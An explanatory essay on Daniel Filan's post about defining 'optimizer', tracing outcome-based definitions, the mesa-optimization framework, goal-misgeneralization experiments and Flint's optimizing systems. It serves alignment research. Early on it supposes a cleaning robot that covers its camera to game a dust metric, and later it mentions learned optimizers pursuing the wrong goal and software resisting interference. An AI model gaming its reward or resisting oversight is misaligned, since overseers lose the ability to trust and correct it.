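# "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers": Daniel Filan's case for defining optimization by internal mechanism

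## The post and its counterexamples

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* is a short blog post about the meaning of the word "optimizer". Daniel Filan, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), published it on 31 August 2018. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use the word for a system that optimizes for something, as a chess program does for winning or evolution, loosely speaking, does for reproduction. They disagree about which systems qualify. Filan argued that a common definition would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, and that a good definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs internally. The paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimization" a year later used his example, and critics have since defended definitions that don't refer to a system's internals.

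### What Filan wanted a definition for

An objective function gives each possible outcome or option a score. Machine learning uses objective functions to build programs, usually neural networks, whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. The objective function scores how well the network does at some task. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved a little, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. (Gradient ascent uses the same procedure to raise a score.) People choose the objective and the training procedure, but nobody writes the computation that the resulting trained model performs.

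Optimization might happen in two places. When Filan interviewed the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on his podcast, AXRP, in 2021, he began with the ordinary case, in which people optimize to produce a model, and then turned to the case in which the model itself optimizes to perform well. The second case is what worried Filan in 2018. Suppose someone uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for reward, to select a controller, a neural network that takes in a percept and returns an action. Unknown to its makers, the controller might itself optimize by searching for actions that score well on some metric. The controller did well in training because that metric stayed close to the reward, but the two could diverge later. As a hypothetical example, a cleaning robot rewarded for clean floors might choose its actions by how little dust its camera will register, and behave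 perfectly until it finds a way to cover the camera.

Filan would therefore like to tell from looking at an algorithm whether it optimizes, before anyone runs it. This requires a definition that is objective and that someone with the source code can apply.

One familiar definition calls a system an optimizer if people can't usefully predict its behavior mechanically but can predict it by assuming that it comes close to optimizing some objective. This definition fails when someone has the system's source code, which is the situation Filan cares about. That person can compute the behavior mechanically, step by step, so the system wouldn't count as an optimizer, whatever the code did. The definition may still be useful to people watching a stranger or an animal.

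### Two definitions by outcome

Filan mainly argues against definitions of optimization based on results. On this view, a system optimizes an objective function to the extent that the function reaches much higher values than it would if the system did not exist or were doing some other random thing. Filan includes proposals by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld in this group, though both are more careful than this summary.

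Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a way of measuring how many outcomes there are. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that the system achieved, divide by the total, and take the logarithm:

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

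The answer is measured in bits, and each additional bit means the target is half as large. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,024 of the possible arrangements of matter in a bottle's neck would keep the water in at least as well as the lid does. Since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, the lid scores 10 bits.

Yudkowsky does not think a high score is enough to call something an optimizer. Supposing that a mind with certain preferences is at work adds complexity, which has to be justified by better predictions. There must also be no better description that makes talk of optimization unnecessary. In his example of a coin that always lands heads, there is no need to suppose that the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is enough to predict every flip.

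The proposal that Filan credits to Oesterheld is most likely the one in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015). Oesterheld's purpose there is ethical. He wants to state preference utilitarianism, roughly the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, for a world made of nothing but cells that change state by fixed rules. Such a world has no list of agents. It contains only patterns of cells, which he calls structures, so he needs a rule for attributing goals to an arbitrary structure. His starting thought is that one could place an odd organism in various environments and see which quantities go up. But some quantities go up anyway (entropy does, with or without the organism), and some candidate goals are so contrived that they deserve little credence. Bayes' theorem takes care of both. Leaving out his index for time, the probability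 that structure $s$ has utility function $u$ (an objective function over whole histories of the world) is

$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}$$

Here $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximize $u$ would pick $s$, and $P(u)$ is a prior that favors utility functions with short descriptions.

The formula also applies to the invented lid. Suppose $N$ structures could occupy the neck of the bottle. A chooser with no preference picks the lid with probability $1/N$. A chooser who wants to keep the water in, and who picks evenly among the arrangements that do so, picks it with probability $1{,}024/N$. The odds therefore favor "keep the water in" over "no preference" by 1,024 to 1, which corresponds to Yudkowsky's 10 bits. The prior then halves these odds for every extra bit needed to describe the goal. If the description takes 6 extra bits, the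 odds are still 16 to 1 that the lid has a goal.

Oesterheld observes that a physical structure has no "true intentions" beyond its physics, so he treats two hypotheses as the same: that $u$ is the goal of the structure, and that maximizing $u$ was the goal of some entity that chose the structure. The second is true of a bottle cap, because somebody chose it to keep water in. Filan disputes that the first is true as well.

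### The lid and the liver

A lid keeps water in a bottle. If it were removed, loosened or pierced, the water would probably leave before long, by evaporation or because somebody knocked the bottle over. By the outcome test, then, the lid is optimizing for the water to stay in the bottle. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the lid is a rigid object and whoever designed it did the optimizing. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, came up with the example in a conversation with Filan. According to a later comment under the post, Demski deserves between half and all of the credit for it.

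Filan does not find the lid a very compelling counterexample, because Yudkowsky can reply that "a rigid object of such and such a shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer for water in bottles", which rules out the lid as it did the coin. But Filan is uneasy about this reply. He thinks some systems are surely optimizers even though they fall short of the optimum in complicated ways that anyone with the source code could easily predict. An illustration would be a route planner that compares thousands of routes but always miscounts the tolls on one bridge. Its code is a better description than "it finds the cheapest route" because the code predicts every answer, including the mistakes, yet the program is plainly searching for cheap routes.

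Yudkowsky concedes the general point. He calls his condition more epistemic than physical, and remarks that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a collection of moving parts without needing to mention the human's aims. This is fine for a theory of when it is useful to talk about goals, but it is a serious problem for a test that a programmer is supposed to apply to code, because humans would stop counting as optimizers once the observer became clever enough.

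Filan uses his own liver as a counterexample that is too complex and hard to describe to be dismissed as a rigid object of a certain shape. If it vanished or behaved very differently, he would die, earn nothing, and have much less in the bank. With the rest of his body held fixed, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make his balance much higher. By the outcome test, then, the liver looks close to optimal for his bank balance. Yet it seems wrong to call it a bank-balance optimizer. It seems better to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, even though Filan believes this account of its behavior is less precise. One commenter could not see why it was less precise, and the post does not explain. The liver is connected to money because evolution, which was something like an optimization process for reproduction, produced the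 liver, and the liver supports a body that can hold a job.

The post presents the liver example as a stronger version of the lid example, but they raise different questions. The dispute over the lid is whether it optimizes at all, while the dispute over the liver is what it optimizes for, and Filan himself allows that the liver "sort of" optimizes some aspects of digestion. A defender of Oesterheld could answer that "keep this body alive" has a much shorter description than "maximize the balance of this man's bank account", so the prior already picks the better goal. That reply has some force, but it still treats the liver as an optimizer of survival, and it is no clearer whether that is right than whether the lid is an optimizer.

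Filan writes that he does not know what a better definition would look like, but he thinks it should involve the internal details of the algorithm that a physical system implements. His one example is gradient ascent, which is recognizable as optimization because each step improves the objective a little. For example, the function $f(x) = -(x-3)^2$ is highest at $x = 3$, and gradient ascent can search for that point by repeatedly adding to $x$ one tenth of the slope of $f$ at $x$. Starting from $x = 0$, this rule goes to 0.6 and then to 1.08, and $f$ rises from −9 to −5.76 to about −3.69. We can tell that $f$ will rise without running the rule, because a line of algebra shows that each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 0.8. But this is a single algorithm with an explicit objective. A trained network consists of millions or billions of unlabeled numbers, and Filan offers no general rule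 for finding such a procedure among them.

### Repairs from the comments

Readers of the post tried to save the outcome test by adding to it, and the simplest addition concerned where a system came from. The lid and the liver are both products of powerful optimizers, human designers and evolution respectively. One commenter therefore proposed keeping the test but taking a pass to show that a system is *downstream from* an optimizer of the objective in question. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this category by describing a Toyota Corolla as an optimized object without suggesting that the car optimizes. Filan agreed that the point was important but gave new counterexamples. Without natural selection or the earth's crust there would be far fewer Holiday Inns, so the revised test would class both as downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. It would also class his liver as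 downstream from an optimizer of his income. The commenter then added a requirement of causal descent from the optimizer, which excludes the earth's crust because no hotelier helped make it. The revised test is still of little use for Filan's purpose, because it leaves "optimizer" undefined. Every trained controller is also downstream from an optimizer, the training process, so the programmer would learn nothing new from a positive result.

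Another suggestion is to regard the liver as a health optimizer because it affects the bank balance only through health. That principle alone is too broad, since the liver also affects health only through particular chemical changes, and in the end everything would count as a maximizer of its own exact physical effects. So the commenter added a penalty for complexity and wondered whether to measure complexity relative to the observer's own concepts. Most people would find "it keeps you healthy" simpler than a list of metabolic functions, while a medical scientist would find the list simple too, and more accurate. This seems right as an account of how people describe livers, but it gives the layman and the scientist different answers about the same organ, and Filan had asked for an objective test. It also doesn't resolve the case of the lid, which acts on the water directly.

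A third commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle, which humans could not expect to remove. It would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including against opponents, and the commenter took this to be what makes it a real optimizer and the ordinary cap not. The idea came from the commenter's own *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, which takes up the old philosophical question of whether a thermostat has beliefs about temperature and answers it by checking how well the thermostat's internal variables track temperature across environments. The reply was to ask how one counts and weights the circumstances. In a realistic mix, there are plenty of tasks, such as staying put, at which a boulder beats a person. This objection shows that the idea has no content until somebody specifies a distribution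 over environments, though it does not refute the idea. A different distribution could reverse the ranking.

Someone else proposed that an optimizer needs three things: awareness of the state of some system, at least two possible behaviors that affect that state, and a link from the awareness to the behavior that tends to raise an objective. The cap fails because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver doesn't count as optimizing a bank balance because it senses only blood, which is a very poor proxy for the balance. The proposal therefore handles both of Filan's cases correctly, and it does so by looking at how the system works, as he wanted. Its weakness is that "possible" is vague. The proposer admitted that bubbles in a liquid would count as optimizers for low pressure if one said that they could have moved another way, and was content to leave this unresolved.

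The most radical comment rejected the project, claiming that optimizers exist only in the mind of a human who anthropomorphizes. Bubbles in a boiling pot appear, travel along a gradient, grow, split, merge and vanish, much as bacteria do. Yet nobody minds turning off the stove, in part because people understand bubbles down to the physics and can make more of them at will. On this view, people see agency in things they don't understand, and see less of it as their understanding improves. A reply in the thread offered a counterexample, the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm, which is a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. It keeps an average payoff for each option, adds a bonus for options it has seldom tried, and picks the highest total. A person can understand UCB completely, build it at will, and still regard it as an optimization algorithm.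 The sceptic replied that UCB sounded like a recipe for an agent to follow, not a physical system with no agent in it, and compared it to a chess bot. But a chess bot is a physical system, and its programmers understand it. The claim that things stop seeming like optimizers once people understand them looks false here, for the same reason that "cannot be predicted mechanically" failed as a definition.

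### Optimizing without making a difference

The lid and the liver pass the outcome test, but if Filan is right, they should not, so the test is not sufficient. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that it is not necessary either. He adapts a kind of thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In one such case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible.

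In Filan's version, he is playing Go, imagining what would follow from various moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. He plays fairly well. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan starts to play terribly, dies or disappears. If, to use invented numbers, Filan wins 60 percent of the time against this opponent and Shin would win 95 percent, then removing Filan or scrambling his parts raises his side's chances by 35 points. By the outcome test, he is not optimizing for a win, and if anything he is optimizing for a loss, even though he is searching for winning moves.

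This clearly refutes the version in which only the system is deleted or scrambled. It less clearly applies to Yudkowsky's measure, whose baseline is how probable the outcome would be without any optimization processes around. Shin is an optimization process, so that baseline would exclude him too. Filan notes that some other definitions also handle the case, including Alex Flint's, which is based on the behavior of a whole physical system.

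A reply under the Go post defends the outcome approach by questioning the goal. If Filan's aim were for his side to win by whatever means, failing to let Shin take over would be a shortcoming in his optimization. More likely, he wants to win by himself or to have fun, and he is doing well at those. The reply acknowledges the danger that any behavior can be called perfect optimization for the goal of behaving exactly that way. Imputed goals must therefore be simple in some background language, a constraint the reply credits to the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy. This constraint plays the same role as Oesterheld's prior.

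The same reply then raises a difficulty for the constraint. Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her exhaustive evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but they have deceived her, and it destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses the button regularly. "Destroy paintings" is a simple goal that perfectly fits the results of her actions. To avoid attributing it to her, an observer has to average over all the worlds she might be in, given her evidence, and see that in most of them the button creates paintings. This requires a probability distribution over worlds. If the observer uses one fixed distribution for every agent, any agent with different expectations will look foolish or perverse. The alternative is to extract Alice's own expectations from her, which requires knowing how she represents the world, a problem that alignment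 researchers call ontology identification. The reply's author thinks this is the central problem and sees no way around it. If so, even an observer using a definition that starts from outcomes has to look inside the system to assign the right goal.

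## The case for defining optimizers by what happens inside

Filan had asked for a definition that refers to a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which cites his post, supplied one. It uses the bottle cap to distinguish a system's purpose, which is what something has optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. The cap has a purpose, which its designer gave it by searching through possible tools, but it has no goal, because it runs no optimization algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues think most image classifiers also have a purpose but no goal, because training has optimized them for low error but they generally don't optimize anything themselves.

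The 2019 paper addresses the risk that a trained model's goals will differ from the ones training selected it for. It therefore depends on a distinction that Oesterheld had declined to draw, between having a goal and being chosen by something that has that goal.

### The definition and its vocabulary

Under the paper's definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The designer's search for a good bottle cap therefore doesn't make the cap an optimizer, because that search happens outside the cap. The options can be outputs, plans, policies, strategies or anything similar, so gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of a network's parameters, and a route planner qualifies because it searches through routes. The system must also contain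 the objective, as a route planner contains a rule for adding up the minutes on each route, even if an observer could describe the system's behavior with an objective.

Two systems with identical behavior can therefore differ in whether they are optimizers. A route planner and a printed table of the best route between every pair of towns could give the same answers, but only the planner would qualify. The definition also handles cases that were problems for the outcome test. The planner that always miscounts one toll still qualifies because it is searching, and so does Filan when he plays Go, regardless of who is standing behind him.

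The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to apply than it looks. On AXRP, Filan described a maze program written by a bad programmer. A variable named "my_utility" holds the length of a path, and a function named "my_maximizer" actually minimizes it, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the quantity labeled as utility, and that anyone who could see only the names would get it backwards. This seems right, but it means that finding an objective requires knowing how the program uses a stored quantity, as well as where it is stored. Trained networks have no variable names, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer, because current tools are limited and there is no "general and precise" definition of one.

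The paper's other terms build on this one. The *base optimizer* is the training process, usually some form of gradient descent, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to choose between models. If the model it finds is itself an optimizer, that model is a *mesa-optimizer*. The paper uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to place this optimizer one level below the training process. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. Programmers don't write this criterion, and training just happens to find a model whose criterion produced good results on the training data.

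A system's *behavioral objective* is the objective its behavior appears to optimize. More formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's reward function from its actions, would recover. Arguably every system has one, even a brick, which perfectly optimizes an objective that gives 1 if the brick does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise. "Risks from Learned Optimization" says that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful. A mesa-optimizer is more likely to have a behavioral objective worth knowing, because it picks its outputs to score well on some objective. But a capable system's behavioral objective can differ from any objective it pursues internally. Hubinger's example in the interview was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. They behaved as though they were trying to win, but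 he guessed that they were mostly a collection of heuristics that training had selected for winning, with little search and no very coherent objective inside.

### Two models that training cannot tell apart

Hubinger's main reason for looking inside is to predict how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer, and what that optimizer will optimize for. Suppose a developer trains a model on small mazes, with a green arrow at the exit of each, and rewards it for getting out. The developer then deploys it in larger mazes with the arrow at a random place in the middle. The model might be unable to solve larger mazes. If it can solve them, it might go to the exit or, just as competently, to the arrow. The developer could not have predicted which from the model's behavior in training, because the exit and the arrow were in the same place in every training maze.

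Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behavior. People also know far more about a network's outputs than about its internals. So it might be easier to predict that training will produce something that behaves like an optimizer than to predict what algorithm it will run. Hubinger agreed that training focuses on behavior, and considered this a problem in itself. But if several models behave identically in training, their behavior can't explain why training produces one of them and not another. The explanation has to come from inductive biases, a training method's tendencies to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. According to Hubinger, these biases act on internals. For example, they might favor a model that is simpler to implement, and nobody can estimate how simple an optimizer is without describing its internals.

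The 2019 paper contains a small model of this kind of reasoning. It measures optimization in bits, as Yudkowsky did. Let $P$ be the total that training can spend, $N$ the number of different situations that each need their own policy, and $x$ the amount of search that the trained model does when it runs. Building a model capable of that search costs $f(x)$. Training has to divide what remains among all $N$ situations, while the model can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. The best amount of search is then

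$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

As an invented example, suppose that $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 situations, the best choice is 5 bits of search, and training supplies another 997.5 bits for each situation. With 100 situations, it is 50 bits of search and 75 from training. From 200 situations upwards, training should use all of $P$ to build the search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that this is a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that nothing learned for one situation helps in another. Still, the model gives a reason to expect more mesa-optimizers in more varied environments, and stating that reason requires some idea of what search is and how much optimization power it takes to build.

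The maze example supports the definition less than Hubinger's use of it suggests, because its two models differ in their goals and need not differ in their mechanisms. Both might search for a path, one to the exit and the other to the arrow, or both might follow simple rules for approaching their targets. All four of these models could behave identically in training, and in the larger mazes each would go to its own target whether or not it searched. The example shows that training behavior doesn't determine what a model will do later, but it doesn't show that the presence of search does. It also doesn't rule out a behavioral definition, which can refer to what the model does in all mazes, including those outside training.

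Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a version of the same point without referring to internals. In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its abilities in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong goal. To apply their argument to the maze, suppose the reward in any maze lies between 0 and 1, and the arrow and the exit are in different places in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes. A model that always heads for the arrow loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and does as well as possible in the rest, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best achievable. If training accepts any model within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can accept the arrow-seeker. For example, if training tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, separating the arrow from the exit in one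 maze in a thousand is not enough to exclude the arrow-seeker.

Their remedy doesn't refer to internals either. An adversary keeps choosing the mazes in which the model falls furthest short of the best possible result, so a model that ignored the exit would soon face mazes where the arrow isn't at the exit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure, provided that training can reach such mazes and reward the right behavior in them. In their experiments, existing methods of this type still sometimes misgeneralized, but less than standard training did. This is good evidence that researchers can state and reduce the problem without deciding what counts as an optimizer. But the theorem about standard training shows only that it *could* produce the arrow-seeker. They explicitly leave out inductive bias, so Hubinger's question of which model to expect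 remains open. Even the answer to that question may depend mostly on whether "arrow" is easier to learn than "exit", which researchers can ask about a set of rules as well as about a search.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested a real version of the imagined maze, adapted from an idea of Hubinger's, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the network ignored it and went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined another of their networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area in that corner. This network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. So a developer who asks which of the two goals a network has learned may be wrong to expect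 only one.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who had come up with the bottle cap example, thought the paper's definition covered only one of two things people mean by optimization. In *Selection vs Control*, he describes a selection process as one that can try any option in its search space, get feedback on how good it is, and then try another. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, works like this, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world. It can't start again, and each decision changes which options remain. This also makes its optimization power harder to measure, because an observer has to decide what else could have happened, rather than compare the output with an explicit list of possibilities as in selection.

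Demski illustrates the difference with a series of increasingly agent-like things:

- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. It does its job in a very predictable way.
- A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Actual thermostats represent their target explicitly, but one can imagine similar devices in which no single part does.
- A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat. It achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent target represented anywhere.
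- A guided missile may have a simple model of the world, which it uses to track its target, but it probably steers by formulas and not by search. (Demski was not sure about real missiles.)
- A chess program is a controller during a game, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities.

Only the chess program clearly satisfies the 2019 definition. Demski thinks things become agent-like before they meet that definition, while Hubinger and colleagues write that plants aren't trying to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected. The bottle cap example can't settle this disagreement, because both sides exclude bottle caps. Demski suggests that one could measure "control power" in a way that gives caps a very low score and thermostats a high one, without referring to search. The example is therefore a good argument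 against defining optimizers by outcomes alone, but it gives no reason to define them by search rather than feedback.

One of the paper's authors replied under the post that the choice to single out search rested on an intuition. Given a very unfamiliar input, a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. If true, this would justify the choice, since a system that competently pursues the wrong thing is more dangerous than one that breaks down. But the author had "fairly low confidence" in the argument, because a controller might also behave coherently in a very wide range of situations. The author would have preferred a distinction based purely on behavior, since behavior is what causes the harm, but the team had not found one.

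Another commenter argued that control is often better than search, and that people search only when they don't know what to do. To heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F, one could simulate thousands of heating schedules, but none would beat leaving the heater on until the water is warm enough. Demski replied that search can be most useful when the situation is perfectly known, as in chess, which has no chance or hidden information but in which the best move is still hard to find. The paper's author made a related point about missiles. A formula may be enough to reach a given target, but it would be surprising if formulas alone could also choose a good target and evade countermeasures. This is a reasonable guess about very demanding tasks, but there are many less demanding ones in which a system could do harm without any search.

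The distinction matters in practice because people might try to prevent mesa-optimizers by limiting computation. Search takes time, so the 2019 paper conjectures that penalizing slow models would discourage it. Filan asked on AXRP whether this would help, since a fast lookup table could store everything a dangerous mesa-optimizer would do. Hubinger thought training was very unlikely to find such a table, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions and the table would have to record the results of complex optimization for every situation, including ones outside training. That is a good answer about tables, but it doesn't cover Demski's missile, which could combine a compact model of the world with an explicit goal and a formula for reaching it. Such a controller may be simple enough for training to find, and it uses so little computation that a limit might not prevent it.

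### Whether the definition is too narrow

Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that humans fail the test because most of their optimization is implicit. The 2019 paper offers humans as an example of mesa-optimizers, since evolution produced them and they now pursue aims other than leaving descendants. Barnett suspects that a person making a decision usually compares three or four alternatives at most, after heuristics have already done most of the optimization, and that nobody will find a coherent objective function in the brain. Hubinger said in the interview that humans are mesa-optimizers of a form, though not central examples. People can't search before every muscle movement, but they sometimes compare long-term strategies, and the heuristics they follow the rest of the time may come from such planning.

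A commenter defended the same position with an example of three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. Psychologically, Bob resembles Carol, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice. On this view, some explicit optimization for a bad goal is enough to make a system dangerous, even if most of its behavior has another explanation. This answers the complaint that humans rarely search, but not the complaint about the explicit objective function, since Bob may lack one even while he is planning.

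Barnett's other counterexample is a network that plays in a maze of keys and chests. The player collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. If keys are scarce in training, "go to the nearest key" is a good rule. A simple feedforward network, which passes its input once through a series of layers, could follow a wall until a key came into view and then move toward it. Barnett says this is hardly optimization, yet the network would pursue the wrong thing when keys are plentiful. Langosco and colleagues later built the environment. They trained feedforward networks with twice as many chests as keys and tested them with twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory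 display.

The experiment confirms the failure that Barnett predicted. It leaves open whether the network did any search, because the researchers identified the failure from behavior. They write that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, though they hold that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. A plan to make networks safe by extracting and checking their objectives will fail for a network that heads for the keys without having an explicit objective to extract.

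A system can also search without being dangerous. In *Two senses of “optimizer”*, Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, distinguishes between a system that solves an optimization problem and a system that pushes its environment in some direction. A linear-program solver, which finds the best values for a set of quantities under fixed constraints, runs an optimization algorithm, but it won't steer anything unless someone connects it to the world in a particularly creative way. A simple reinforcement learning agent that stores what it has learned in a table eventually does steer its environment, but in Skalse's view it runs no optimization algorithm internally. Skalse complains that some arguments about AI risk switch from the first sense to the second. They go from software that searches very effectively for a solution to software that acquires resources and stops people from interfering,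 without explaining how one leads to the other.

Hubinger agreed that a solver wouldn't usually modify itself into a system that steers the world, but pointed out that gradient descent could make the change from outside. He expected that in many cases training would produce a solver early on and a world-steering system later. He also thought that search alone was enough to raise one of the paper's main worries, since every search has an objective, which may be the wrong one. He proposed keeping "optimizer" for systems that run a search and using "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. This separates the solver from the chess program by mechanism, as he prefers. But under these definitions the agent with the table is neither an optimizer nor an agent, even though it reliably steers its environment.

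Hubinger and colleagues anticipated much of this in a footnote. They are ultimately worried about optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They consider this assumption reasonable, but write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Barnett's network plausibly has a coherent objective without search. Skalse's solver does search, but its objective doesn't concern the outside world, so search is not sufficient if the objective has to.

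In the discussion of Barnett's post, one of the paper's authors accepted that talk of mesa-optimization was too specific for the practical worry, and separated two claims that the paper had combined. The author was happy to drop the first, that advanced AI systems are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the second, that a trained system's own goals can differ from the reward used to train it. The second claim requires some account of what it means for a system to have a goal, but that account need not mention search.

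## The case for defining them by behavior or by the whole system

In 2020, the alignment researchers Alex Flint and Adam Shimi each gave a definition that does not require search. Flint defines optimization as something that whole physical systems do. Shimi defines goal-directedness, the property of pursuing a goal, by what a system does across all situations.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint proposes defining optimization by the behavior of a whole physical system instead of asking which object does the optimizing. The system is closed and contains everything involved, such as a building site with its workers, food, materials and blueprint. Each arrangement of its parts is a configuration. The system is an *optimizing system* if it tends to move from any configuration in a large set toward a much smaller set, and keeps doing so when something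 disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the large set the *basin of attraction* and the small one the *target configuration set*. The building site qualifies because the workers rebuild a wall if somebody knocks it down. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one changes where the balls come to rest.

His example from computing is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on

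$$f(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2$$

which is zero when $x$ is $\sqrt{2}$. The slope is $4x(x^2-2)$, and at each step the program subtracts one thousandth of the slope from its current estimate. It starts at 1, where the slope is −4, so its next estimate is 1.004, and it creeps up from there to about 1.414. Suppose that someone with a debugger overwrites the estimate with 3 in the middle of the run. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and the program works its way back down to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable they were using.

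The code Flint prints still reaches $\sqrt{2}$ from any positive new value up to about 15. He writes that the basin includes every number the computer can represent, but some numbers fall outside it. If the new value is −3, the program ends at $-\sqrt{2}$. If it is 0, the slope is zero and the program stops at once. If it is 30, each step overshoots by more than the last. The error doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint expects every basin to have an edge.

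Optimization in this sense comes in degrees. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it, but a barrier would stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because it can then cope with barriers too. Flint also asks whether one can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized. This is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree, which grows toward its full size even after somebody cuts through its trunk. And he asks whether a tiny change would give the system a new target. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers could send the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change would make the ball roll to a different place.

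### The lid and the liver again

For the bottle cap, Flint's system consists of the bottle, the cap and the water, and its configurations are the possible positions of the water molecules. The basin and the target are both the set of configurations with all the water inside the bottle, so the system never moves from a larger set to a smaller one. The system also doesn't recover from a disturbance, because a molecule moved outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint regards these as the same point, because the basin would be larger than the target if escaped molecules did return.

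One reader imagined a bottle in a sealed room with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Every stray molecule would eventually hit the cap and end up inside, so the bottle would be an optimizing system under Flint's definition, although its cap senses nothing and searches for nothing. Another commenter observed that even an ordinary cap springs back into shape if you squeeze it slightly. The slightly squeezed shapes are a basin and the resting shape is a target, as with the ball in the valley. So Flint's definition does not make an ordinary capped bottle an optimizing system for keeping water in, but it does make the cap a very weak one for being cap-shaped. Flint could accept this, since he accepts the ball, but it means that his definition excludes less than his treatment of the bottle suggests.

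In the liver example, Flint takes the system to be a person trying to make money, together with the whole economy. The basin is the set of configurations in which the person is healthy and wants money, and the targets are those with a high bank balance. He notes that the balance has no upper limit, so the system has a direction but no final state, which strictly speaking doesn't fit his definition. People get around many obstacles to making money, so the whole is an optimizing system. The liver is necessary for this, as a fuel pump is necessary for a car to move, but nobody asks whether the pump is the true "engine of locomotion". Flint concludes that the question of whether the liver is the optimizer has no answer, and that we should ask only about the whole.

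Filan replied under the essay that a liver clearly is an optimizer, because it performs its tasks reliably and keeps conditions in the body stable. He had been asking whether it optimizes his income, and his answer was no. Flint's test can support this distinction better than his fuel pump example does. The liver works to remove a toxin from the blood, but if a thief empties the owner's bank account, the owner reacts and the liver carries on as before.

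This still does not solve Filan's original problem of judging a single controller from its code, because Flint's definition cannot be applied to a controller until someone specifies its surroundings. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested a way to extend the definition to single objects. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for the task's target. Shah saw that this was too broad. Accounting software would count as an optimizer for correct accounts, because the software and an accountant together form an optimizing system. A liver would again count as an optimizer for its owner's bank balance, since giving one to a person who lacks it restores the system that makes money. He thought it might help to require that the system also withstand changes in what the human does. That would exclude the liver, which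 would not raise the balance if its owner lost interest in money.

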